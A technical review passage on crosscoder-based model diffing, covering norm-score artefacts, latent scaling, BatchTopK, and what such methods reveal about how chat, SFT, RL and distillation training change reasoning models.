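They calculate this once with the base model's activations as the target and once with the trained model's, then take the ratio $\nu = \beta^B/\beta^T$. A feature equally present in both models has a ratio near 1, and one found only in the trained model has a ratio near 0. The division is needed because features in superposition overlap slightly, so even a latent exclusive to the trained model can have a $\beta^B$ a little above zero.

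The basic ratio doesn't distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, but two variants with different targets do. The error ratio's target is what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. This ratio detects a shrunken feature because no other latent has accounted for it. The reconstruction ratio's target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activation, and it detects a decoupled feature because another latent has already added the same direction to the base model's reconstruction.

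| Latent with a norm score of 1 | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage (true strengths 0.3 and 1) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling (equal in both models) | 0 | 1 |
| Direction that the base model never writes | 0 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Both example artefacts fail one of these conditions.

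### Gemma 2 2B under two losses

They tested this on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, using activations from layer 13 of 26. The crosscoder had 73,728 latents and was trained on both web text and chat data. Its L0, the average number of latents active on a token, was about 100.

With the original loss, known as the L1 loss after its penalty, 3,176 latents scored in the chat-only band. Most failed the latent scaling test. About two-thirds (2,132) had a reconstruction ratio above 0.6, which points to decoupling, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. Only 982 had both ratios below 0.6, so at most 31% of the chat-only latents can have met the stricter standard of 0.2 and 0.5. Only 13 had both ratios below 0.2.

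Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK. For each latent on each token, this method multiplies the latent's activation by the sum of its two decoder norms. In a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the activations with the $nk$ largest products and sets the rest to zero, so an average of $k$ latents are active per token. The loss consists of the reconstruction errors and a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. No penalty pushes the base decoder towards zero, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a pair of twins uses two of the $nk$ activations kept, while a single shared latent would use one.

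| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | L1 loss | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents (score at least 0.9) | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only latents (score at most 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents with reconstruction ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Latents with both ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| Latents with both ratios below 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |

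BatchTopK produced far fewer latents that looked new, but many more that survived scaling. The latents in its chat-only band had clear meanings, such as the user stating something false, a personal question to the model, or several kinds of request the model should refuse. The same contrast between the two losses appeared in two Llama chat models, a medical fine-tune, and a reasoning model trained further with RL.

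The 0.9 cut-off is conservative under BatchTopK. At most 134 of the 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2 can score that high, so counting new features by norm score alone would miss at least 167 strong candidates. One possible reason is that a latent's base decoder is fairly long but points in a different direction from its trained-model decoder, in which case the trained-model direction would explain little of the base activation.

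BatchTopK also retains a bias toward shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, is selected over one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. When they selected the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but decoupling returned and the number that passed both ratio tests did not rise.

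### Ranking latents by their effect on the output

A latent can be specific to the chat model without influencing what it writes. For a causal test, Minder and colleagues added a set $S$ of latents to the base model's activation,

$$h_S = h^B + \sum_{j\in S} z_j d_j^T$$

put the result into the chat model at layer 13, and ran the remaining layers. They measured how far the output was from the intact chat model's in reverse KL divergence. The floor was the base activation with nothing added. The text came from 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model.

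One test compared the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 latents that had the highest norm scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder, splitting each set in half by score. Over nine tokens near the start of the answer, where the base and chat models differ most, the top half of the BatchTopK latents reduced the KL gap by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. When the L1 latents were ranked by the two scaling ratios instead, the better half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. The norm score therefore identifies latents that matter to behaviour in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder.

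The crosscoders captured only part of the difference between the models. Using all the latents closed 78% of the gap over the early tokens and 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the crosscoder's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than its reconstruction did. A list of chat-only latents therefore omits some of what training changed, even when every latent on it is genuine.

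In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) got better results from an ordinary SAE trained on the difference $h^T - h^B$ than from a crosscoder. The SAE's reconstruction recovered 88% of the KL gap and its error term recovered 30%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction and error term each recovered about 60%. The SAE explained 82% of the variance in this difference, whereas an SAE trained on the chat model alone explained 91% of the variance in that model's activations. This suggests that part of the activation difference has no effect on behaviour.

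Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, rank latents by their effect on predictions instead of sorting them into exclusive and shared, a distinction they consider blurry. They trained the same kind of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, picked a token where the base and chat models' predictions differed strongly, and calculated how fast the KL divergence would fall if they added each latent's direction to the base model. In one example, where the chat model was refusing a request, steering the base model with the highest-ranked latent halved the divergence at that token. This ranking doesn't establish whether the latents' directions are new, since adding a direction the base model already has, at a token where it would otherwise be inactive, could also reduce the divergence.

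### When only the timing changed

The same ambiguity affects the norm score, even with a perfect training loss. This is a derivation, not an experimental result. Let $e$ be a unit vector that the trained model writes at strength 1 on a certain set of tokens. The base model writes it at the same strength, but on only a fraction $q$ of those tokens. Assume that the crosscoder represents $e$ with one latent, whose activation is 1 on the whole set, and that no second latent separates the tokens where both models write $e$ from those where only the trained model does.

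The trained model's decoder is then simply $e$. The base model's decoder $d$ has to serve both kinds of token, so it minimises

$$q\,\|e-d\|^2 + (1-q)\,\|d\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $d = qe$. The base norm is $q$ times the trained norm, and the score is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

| Share of tokens on which the base model also writes $e$ | $\Delta$ | $R$ | Both scaling ratios |
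|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

At $q = 0.05$ the latent looks new, although the base model already had the direction and training changed only when the model uses it. Latent scaling doesn't correct this. The best multiplier for the base model is the average strength of $e$ over the tokens where the latent fires, which is $q$, and the multiplier for the trained model is 1. The base reconstruction also contains $qe$, so the error and reconstruction ratios are both 0.05 and the latent easily passes both thresholds. BatchTopK doesn't help, because the shrinkage comes from least squares and not from a penalty. An L1 penalty would shrink the base decoder further.

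The effects of changes in strength and timing multiply. If the base model writes $e$ at half strength on 40% of the tokens, its decoder norm shrinks to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the trained model's, and the score again reaches 0.9.

Relaxing the assumption to allow a second latent changes the scores more than the conclusion. One latent could cover the tokens where both models write $e$ and score 0.5, while the other could cover the tokens where only the trained model writes $e$ and score 1. The second latent describes its tokens correctly, but its direction is one the base model already writes. It is also part of the three-latent description that Minder and colleagues consider ideal for partial overlap.

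They acknowledge that the crosscoder cannot distinguish new latents from existing ones whose activation patterns have shifted. Their L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs that look like such shifts, each with a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, and in some they almost never coincided. If decoupling alone were responsible, they would fire together. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues deliberately produced the effect with synthetic activations, where features that rarely fired in both models at once appeared exclusive to one or the other.

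This may also help explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents on the two sides in Anthropic's models. Most exclusive latents should belong to the trained model if training mainly added features, but both sides would gain them if training moved old features from some contexts to others. They consider this explanation plausible. The near-equal split can't be a general rule, though, since the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had 134 exclusive latents on one side and 5 on the other.

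One check on a supposedly new latent is to take its trained-model decoder and look for any text on which the base model's activations vary along the same direction. Latent scaling can't do this because its formula gives no weight to tokens where the latent is inactive. If the base model does write the direction elsewhere, the score reflects a change of timing or strength. Decoder norms don't show whether training had to build a new detector to produce the new timing, which is the question raised by case B. An SAE trained on activation differences needs the same check. On a token where only the trained model writes the direction, the difference vector is $e_1$ if that direction is old and $e_3$ if it is new, and the dictionary learns both in the same way.

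### Equal norms with different directions

The norm score can also miss a new direction. If the base model writes $e_1$ on certain tokens and the trained model writes $e_3$ at the same strength on the same tokens, one latent can represent both. Its two decoder vectors are at right angles but have equal norms, so the latent scores 0.5 and counts as shared.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) report an extreme case in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They compared two small five-layer language models trained on the same data. One was dense, meaning it uses all its weights on every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though the cosine between each latent's two decoder vectors was near zero. When the researchers reserved some latents as shared,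 those latents had a cosine near 1, as tied decoder vectors guarantee. The decoder vectors of other latents in the shared range still did not align, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions.

These two models started training separately, so their coordinates had no reason to match. A base model and its fine-tuned version start from the same weights, and their shared latents are usually much better aligned. Lindsey and colleagues found high alignment in almost all cases, but for a few thousand latents it was very low or negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. In Gemma 2 2B, 90% of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 under the L1 loss, but only 61% did under BatchTopK, leaving about 24,000 that did not. Since the results differ so much between the two losses for the same pair of models, a good part of the misalignment probably comes from the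 dictionaries and not from chat training.

Researchers should check the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vectors in the two models before reporting it as shared, because norms don't show whether the vectors point in the same direction. A low cosine could mean that an old concept has a new direction, that two unrelated features happen to fire together, or that a decoder vector was poorly estimated.

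Equal decoder norms also don't establish which model's activations make the latent fire, since the joint encoder can rely mostly on one model. *fmxcoders* reports a similar mismatch in crosscoders that span the layers of a single model. Their decoder norms were spread evenly across layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively drove each latent.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken address the preference for shared latents by dividing the dictionary before training. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder has one group of latents for each model and a third group for both. A dedicated latent neither reads from the other model nor contributes to its reconstruction. For a base and a trained model, with groups $I_B$, $I_T$ and $I_S$, the main part of the loss is

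$$\Big\|h^B - \sum_{j\in I_B\cup I_S} z_j d_j^B\Big\|^2 + \Big\|h^T - \sum_{j\in I_T\cup I_S} z_j d_j^T\Big\|^2$$

leaving out biases and a term that revives inactive latents. BatchTopK keeps the activations sparse. Because the other model's error doesn't affect a dedicated latent during training, the latent is under no pressure to become shared.

The design fixes the norm score of a dedicated latent at exactly 0 or 1, so the score no longer provides any evidence. The number of exclusive latents provides none either, because the researcher chooses it in advance (5% of the dictionary in one experiment). In tests on synthetic data, the design found more of the truly exclusive features but generally produced more false positives.

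Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore needed a separate measure of exclusivity. Without using the crosscoder, they fit a linear map from one model's activation space to the other's and applied it to a latent's decoder vector. They then steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the mapped one, and a language model rated how similar the resulting behaviours were, from 1 (different) to 5 (identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means that the mapped vector did not reproduce the original's effect.

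They applied it to two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The scores of dedicated latents clustered near 5. They compared these with the 500 latents that had the most extreme norm scores for each model in a standard crosscoder. The scores of those latents split into two groups, with many scores of 1, even though the latents' average $R$ was 0.89 on the Llama side. For shared latents, the two designs gave almost identical distributions. The comparison covered only latents that were interpretable and had a clear effect when used for steering, and the researchers checked 25 of the ratings by hand.

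The exclusivity score could catch the timing error when applied to a base model and its reasoning-trained version. If training only made the model write $e_1$ more often, steering the base model along $e_1$ should still have its usual effect, so the latent would score 1 for exclusivity despite a norm score near 1. But the exclusivity score can be wrong for a different reason, because it depends on how later layers respond. In case C, the trained model turns $e_1$ into "Wait" and the base model doesn't, so steering would affect the two models differently, and the latent could score 5 even though the base model already had the direction.

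## What crosscoders report about reasoning models

Crosscoder studies of reasoning models disagree about whether training adds features, and much of the disagreement depends on which type of crosscoder they use. Two early studies examined distilled models using crosscoders trained with the L1 loss, which tends to overstate the number of latents that only the trained model has.

### Distilled models and the word "wait"

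Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on the 1.5B, 7B and 14B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen, each paired with its base model. Each crosscoder had 32,768 latents and read the residual stream at half depth, on an equal mix of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and general text. They scored each latent by $R$, the distilled model's share of the sum of the two models' decoder norms. Most latents scored near 0.5, and the number of latents fell roughly exponentially towards 0 and 1. Some of the 100 highest-scoring latents fired when the model expressed doubt about its last step or checked a calculation. The average score was highest for the 14B model, which they interpret as evidence that larger distilled models have more features of their own. Activation vectors with larger norms in the distilled model would also raise the average.

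To test causation, they zeroed latents that had $R$ above 0.5 and fired often on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". The distilled model's logits for those words dropped sharply, while the base model's barely moved. This result is partly circular because latents with $R$ above 0.5 contribute more to the distilled model's activation by definition, so zeroing them removes less from the base model. Better evidence is that steering the base model with related latents did not make it correct itself more often. But this could also happen in case C, where the base model has the direction but no later layer turns it into "Wait".

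*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* trained an L1 crosscoder of the same size on Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It then used gradients to estimate how much zeroing each latent would change the reasoning model's probability of writing "wait", averaged over 620 traces cut off just before the word. It examined the 50 latents that raised this probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. Both groups contained many shared latents. No latent in the group that raised the probability belonged only to the base model, and the group that lowered it had more latents belonging only to the reasoning model than the group that raised it. The paper advises caution about labelling latents as shared or specific to one model, because the L1 loss has known artefacts.

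They also steered the reasoning model with four of the latents, one at a time, for the first 100 tokens of its answers to 100 MATH500 problems. Answers grew 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed within three points of the original 81% for three latents and fell to 61% for the fourth, which promotes "wait". These latents influence the reasoning model, but a feature already present in the base model could too.

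### SFT and RL on the same problems

Shi and colleagues compared SFT and RL directly, using their paired copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. Both copies in each pair trained for one pass over the same 47,000 math problems. The SFT copy trained on correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, with a learning rate 50 times higher than the RL copy's.

They trained an L1 crosscoder on the middle layer of each pair and scored latents by $R$. Most latents scored near 0.5 after both SFT and RL. After SFT, a substantial number scored above 0.8, with some close to 1, and others scored close to 0. After RL, very few reached either end. They show these tails as histograms without counts, so the size of the contrast is hard to judge. The 0.8 threshold is also fairly lenient. A latent reaches it when its base norm is a quarter of its trained norm, which would happen if the base model already had the direction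 but wrote it on only a quarter of the relevant tokens.

A crosscoder trained on all three models at once (base, SFT and RL) gave the same overall result, as did a repetition with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper also compares the 50 highest-scoring latents between checkpoints, using a separate crosscoder for each fifth of the training run. Many of the same SFT latents stayed at the top from early on, while the RL lists barely overlapped until near the end. The paper interprets this as RL gradually trying out and reordering features. But if hardly any latents are specific to the RL copy, the top 50 will have nearly equal scores, and small errors could reshuffle the list. Matching latents between separately trained crosscoders is also difficult, which the paper gives as a reason for building the three-model version.

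To find what lets RL on mathematics help with other subjects, they took questions that the RL copy answered correctly and the base model answered wrongly. They looked for latents that were more active in the RL copy at the last token, and kept those that stood out on all five non-mathematical benchmarks. This left 50 latents for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model. They set these latents to zero in the RL copy, or to a fixed high value in the base model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, on questions selected in the same way. The last two benchmarks in the table were not used to choose the latents.

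| Benchmark | Zeroed in RL copy, 4B | Zeroed in RL copy, 7B | Amplified in base, 4B | Amplified in base, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
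| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model has the necessary knowledge and circuitry but doesn't normally activate it, which would be reweighting. Their results support this less strongly than they appear to. On the selected questions, the RL copy starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the RL copy's score and raise the base model's. Random guessing would gain the base model 25 points on LogiQA, which offers four answers per question, and 50 on PIQA, which offers two. The reported gains on both are no larger than that. The SciQ gains are harder to dismiss, because even a model that always switched to a random different answer would gain only 33 points. Shi and colleagues don't report a control that amplifies the same number of randomly chosen latents, which would show how much of the rest is due to disturbance.

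### Does the contrast survive the L1 loss?

Shi and colleagues used the same loss for SFT and RL, but its artefacts don't cancel out of the comparison, because their size depends on how much training changed the model. To see this in the formula for complete shrinkage, suppose the trained model writes a direction at strength 1, the base model writes it on the same tokens at a lower strength, and the penalty is $\lambda = 0.6$.

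| Strength in base model | True $R$ | $R$ under the L1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The penalty hardly affects a small change, but it pushes a large one to the end of the scale. If RL made many small adjustments and SFT made many large ones, the histograms would look like those Shi and colleagues found, even if neither method created a feature. Latent decoupling probably has a similar effect, since it becomes more likely when the two models use a feature on different tokens.

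The finding that SFT changed the middle layer more than RL therefore probably holds, and SFT's much higher learning rate would also lead one to expect it. The claim that SFT introduced many new features needs further tests, because Shi and colleagues scored their latents by decoder norm alone, and most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B failed latent scaling. Retraining with BatchTopK would be an obvious check. Comparing SFT and RL checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the base model would also separate the effect of the training method from that of the amount of change.

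Other work gives mixed support. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (2025) also uses crosscoders, but concludes that SFT on chains of thought repurposes features the base model already had and suppresses some that only the base model used. Blocking gradient updates to the shared features kept the model from learning to reason, but blocking updates to the base-only features did not. Venhoff and colleagues, however, found a similar contrast between RL and distillation by a different method, steering the base model.

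### Reading one model's features at a time

Decoder norms are a poor measure of how a model's use of a feature changes. A latent has one activation per token, shared by all the models, and one decoder vector per model, fixed across the dataset. Suppose a model writes a direction $e$ on "Wait" and "Hmm" before training and on "Hmm" and "So" afterwards, and the three words are equally common. If one latent has activation 1 on all three words, its best decoder vector is $\tfrac{2}{3}e$ for both versions of the model. Because the norms are equal, the latent looks shared and unchanged, even though the model now writes $e$ on "So" instead of "Wait".

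Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, developed the swap readout to measure such changes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, as in RL, but at every token the update moves its next-token distribution towards a teacher's. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders on three models: the student before this training, the student after it, and the teacher. The encoder therefore has three slots for activations. The swap readout uses them as follows:

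1. Run one version of the student on a text, record its activation at each token, and rescale it to the average norm of the untrained student's activations.
2. Put this activation into both student slots.
3. Put the teacher's activation on the same token into the teacher slot.
4. Run the encoder and list the latents that fire.
5. Repeat with the other version of the student, keeping the text and the teacher's activation the same, and compare the two lists.

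If $W_B$, $W_O$ and $W_T$ are the encoder weights for the student before training, the student after training and the teacher, the input to the latents when reading student version $s$ is

$$a_s = (W_B + W_O)\,h_s + W_T h_T + b$$

The teacher's term is the same in both readings, so $a_s$ changes only if the student's activation changes.

Putting each student into its own slot and leaving the other slot empty gives an unreliable reading. The two students' activations differ by only 7% to 12% of their norm, so the crosscoder nearly always receives two similar vectors, and only the sum of a latent's two weights matters. A latent with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore behaves almost the same in training as one with weights of 1.7 and −0.7. With one slot empty, the first responds at 0.5 to either student, while the second responds at 1.7 to one and −0.7 to the other. The swap readout gives 1 in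 every case. In practice, the part of the weights that training left undetermined contributed at least as much to the single-slot reading as the learned part, and the single-slot and swap readings agreed on only about a third of active latents.

This also casts some doubt on how Shi and colleagues chose the latents they tied to generalisation. They encoded the base model and the RL copy separately, each through its own part of the encoder. If their weights were similarly undetermined, the choice of 50 and 16 latents was partly arbitrary, so the lack of a control with random latents matters more.

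The swap readout reconstructed both students about as well as the normal encoding did, explaining 81% to 82% of the variance. It can still understate a change, because the teacher's fixed contribution can keep a latent above its firing threshold in both readings when the student alone would have switched it off.

### What on-policy distillation changed

In the three main experiments, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned from three teachers. One, JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, is an RL-trained version of the student, and the other two have 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is the average over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

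| Teacher | Student's accuracy | Share of the teacher's lead recovered | Frequently used latents within 20% of their old firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 41.6% → 56.6% | 80% | 98.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 41.6% → 49.4% | 26% | 99.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.6% → 43.5% | 9% | 99.4% |

Yu and colleagues say that a model dominates a latent if it accounts for more than half of the latent's total decoder norm across the three models. The trained student dominated no latents. Across 3 million held-out tokens, every latent that fired at least 10 times in one version of the student also fired at least once in the other.

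The count of dominated latents would miss a new feature that RL gave the JustRL teacher and the student then copied. The teacher and the trained student would split that latent's decoder norm equally, so neither would dominate, and the untrained student would have none. But such a latent would make the norm shares of the trained and untrained students differ, and their distributions coincided. The trained student would also have gained a latent that had never fired before, and it gained none. These two results are better evidence than the count that the crosscoder contains no copied feature.

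The JustRL result is the most informative of the three because the student improved by 15 points without any sign of a new feature. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, the student's output changed by only 0.008 nats, so there was little for the crosscoder to detect. The larger teachers dominated some latents, 42 for Skywork and 30 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the student's share of these stayed at 0.19 throughout. However, the examples that Yu and colleagues describe respond mostly to film titles, religious texts, place names, the dates of web posts and the like, and copying those would have helped the student little with the mathematics problems it was trained on.

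A latent's firing rate can stay the same even if the tokens it fires on change. With the JustRL teacher, about 12% of the latents active on an average token changed, compared with 8% for the other two. Several of the largest changes in firing rate were at what Yu and colleagues call decision tokens, words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "So" where the model selects its next step. After training, a "Wait" latent fired 35% less often (34% less in the teacher), and a "maybe" latent fired 42% more often (52% more in the teacher). The firing rate of one latent for "So" and "Therefore" fell by 35% while that of another rose by 34%, so training did not uniformly reduce the student's use of such features.

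Decision-token latents made up 0.4% of the dictionary but 6 of the 50 latents (12%) whose firing rate changed most under JustRL. The other 44 fire mainly on other things. The figure was 2 of 50 for Skywork and none for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The pattern is clearer in the student's output. With JustRL and Skywork as teachers, positions where the student wrote a decision token were overrepresented by a factor of four to seven among the 5% of positions that changed most.

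All three experiments started from a student that was already a reasoning model. If DeepSeek's earlier SFT created features for reasoning, they would be present both before and after on-policy distillation, and the crosscoder would correctly classify them as shared. The results therefore show how further training refines a reasoning model, but provide little evidence about how a base model becomes one.

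### Imposing the change without training

A further experiment did start from a base model, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and a GRPO-trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base as the teacher. Before on-policy distillation, Yu and colleagues gave one copy of the student a short SFT warm-up on 704 of the teacher's correct solutions. The warm-up alone raised average accuracy from 9.7% to 18.9%. In a crosscoder trained on the student before and after the warm-up, every latent had an $R$ close to 0.5. The swap readout showed no gained latents either.

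This conflicts with the many exclusive latents that Shi and colleagues found after SFT. Yu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of where the solutions came from, since their warm-up used the same teacher and the same kind of problems as the distillation that followed. Other differences between the studies could also explain the conflict. Yu and colleagues' warm-up was far smaller and trained only a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the weights, whereas Shi and colleagues updated every weight. The crosscoders also used different losses.

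They then tested whether the changes in latents accounted for the benefit of the warm-up. At each token, they ran the student before and after the warm-up on the text so far and read both with the swap readout. They used the crosscoder's decoder to convert the difference in latent activations into a vector, and added it to the residual stream of a student trained with on-policy distillation but no warm-up. They also subtracted it from the residual stream of the student trained with both the warm-up and on-policy distillation. As a control, they shuffled the changes among the latents before decoding.

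| Student | Change to its activations | Accuracy | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled directly | None | 18.6% | |
| Distilled directly | Warm-up's change added | 21.3% | +2.7 (0.5 to 6.0) |
| Distilled directly | Shuffled change added | 15.9% | −2.7 (−5.4 to 0.3) |
| Warm-up, then distilled | None | 21.9% | |
| Warm-up, then distilled | Warm-up's change subtracted | 19.2% | −2.7 (−5.3 to −0.4) |
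| Warm-up, then distilled | Shuffled change subtracted | 23.4% | +1.5 (−0.8 to 4.1) |

Adding the change closed 2.7 of the 3.3 points between the two students, a recovered fraction of 82%. The intervals are wide, with 100 problems and eight answers to each, but subtracting the change reversed the effect, and adding a shuffled version did not reproduce it. The shuffled change was somewhat smaller, at 4.5% of the activation's norm instead of 6.2%, but the difference in size doesn't explain why it moved accuracy in the opposite direction.

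The experiment is good evidence that the warm-up's benefit can pass through directions the student already had, but it does not rule out that the warm-up built a new detector. The steered student's weights stayed the same, but the warmed-up student ran alongside it at every token and determined which latents to change and when. If the warm-up had taught the warmed-up student to detect a new condition, as in some versions of case B, the intervention would have used that detector's output. The token-substitution experiment of Zhang and colleagues has the same limitation.

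### Tool use and reserved slots

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion that seems opposed to the one about on-policy distillation. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by RL to call external tools in a fixed format. They used Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder, which reserves some latents for each model. In the main steering experiment, it reserved 10% of its 8,192 latents for each.

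They ranked the RL-trained model's reserved latents by how well they separated tool-use text from general text, then amplified the best ones in that model. Amplifying a single latent at layer 13 raised the share of prompts with a correct tool call by 65 points (95% interval 47.9 to 82.1, from 40 prompts). Amplifying more of the reserved latents did not improve on this. Amplifying a single latent raised the share by at least 35 points at seven of the nine layers they tried.

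The score favors this kind of intervention because it counts a response as correct if it names a tool from the prompt, whether or not the call is useful. In the paper's printed example, the unsteered model asks what the user wants, while the steered model makes up a request about splitting a list of numbers and then calls the right tool for it. The paper acknowledges that the test measured how inclined the model is to call tools, and that it did not try a better prompt to get the base model to call them. It also doesn't report removing the latent, so it is unclear whether the RL-trained model ordinarily depends on it.

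The large influence of one reserved latent is a real finding about control, because the design doesn't guarantee that steering with a reserved latent will have a large effect. At two layers, the RL-trained model had no reserved latents associated with tool use. Shared latents might also have worked better, but the best single one gained 32.5 points, and it took 38 of them to gain 62.5. However, an architecture with reserved slots could not have given a different answer about novelty.

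The crosscoder's design makes this latent exclusive to the RL-trained model even if the base model writes the same direction on the same tokens, so its exclusivity is not a finding. Shportko and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the design matters. The decoder vectors of their reserved latents formed a separate cluster, but in a standard crosscoder of the same size, those of the latents most skewed toward one model mixed with the rest. They conclude that partitioning the latents causes the separation.

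The standard crosscoder's results also make the reserved slots look less essential. Its best single latent gained 47.5 points (interval 27.0 to 68.0, which overlaps the reserved latent's interval), and 33 latents together gained 70. That single latent's decoder norms and scaling ratios would be better evidence about novelty, since nothing forced it to be exclusive. Steering the base model along the reserved latent's direction, as in Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusivity score, would also help test for novelty.

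A simple control would test whether the "exclusive" label reflects a real difference between the models. A researcher could train the same crosscoder with the RL-trained model on both sides, so that there is no difference to find. The reserved slots would still fill up, and some latents in them would probably respond to tool calls. If amplifying one of those raised the score by a similar amount, the original result would be evidence that a feature strongly affects tool use, but it wouldn't indicate whether RL created that feature.

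## Rebuilding the reasoning model from the base model

A crosscoder sorts latents into shared and exclusive ones, but it doesn't show whether the shared ones are enough to reproduce the reasoning model's performance. A more direct test adds a restricted set of parts to the base model and measures the recovered fraction, which is the share of the performance gap between the base and reasoning models that those parts close.

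The meaning of a high recovery fraction depends on what the researcher adds to the base model. If the researcher adds only one number that scales an existing feature, any gain must come from machinery the base model already had. Adding the whole difference between the two models' weights gives 100% recovery by definition, so the result can't show whether training built a new mechanism or reweighted existing features. Published rebuilds fall between these extremes.

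### A few vectors and a trigger

Venhoff and colleagues allow very little. They add between 5 and 15 steering vectors to the base model and use the reasoning model to decide when each one applies. The final version of their paper, for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes this construction:

1. Average the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its traces and train a very small SAE on the averages. Each latent becomes a category of sentence, which a language model names, such as "Numeric Computation" or "Problem Restatement".
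2. Have the reasoning model answer 9,794 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer.
3. Run the base model over these answers and mark every position where its greedy token differs from the token the reasoning model wrote.
4. Label each marked position with the SAE's most active category, read from the reasoning model's activation there.
5. Train one vector $V_c$ for each category $c$, along with a small network that sets its strength. At a marked position $p$, the base model's activation $h_p$ becomes

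$$h_p + \alpha(h_p, c)\,V_c$$

where $\alpha$ is never negative. The loss is the cross-entropy on the reasoning model's next token, at the marked positions only.

The base model's weights never change. Training results vary from run to run, so they train three sets of vectors for each pair and keep the set with the highest recovery on 788 separate questions. When the hybrid answers a new problem, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model processes the same text. When their next-token predictions differ, the SAE uses the reasoning model's activation to select a category, and the hybrid adds the matching vector.

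Venhoff and colleagues report that, across nine model pairs, the hybrids recovered roughly 76% of the gap for RL-trained models and only 11% for distilled ones. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones. The table shows the share of tokens that the hybrid steered on MATH500.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Tokens steered |
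|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | RL | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | RL | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 12.9% |
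| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | SFT and RL | 22.7% |

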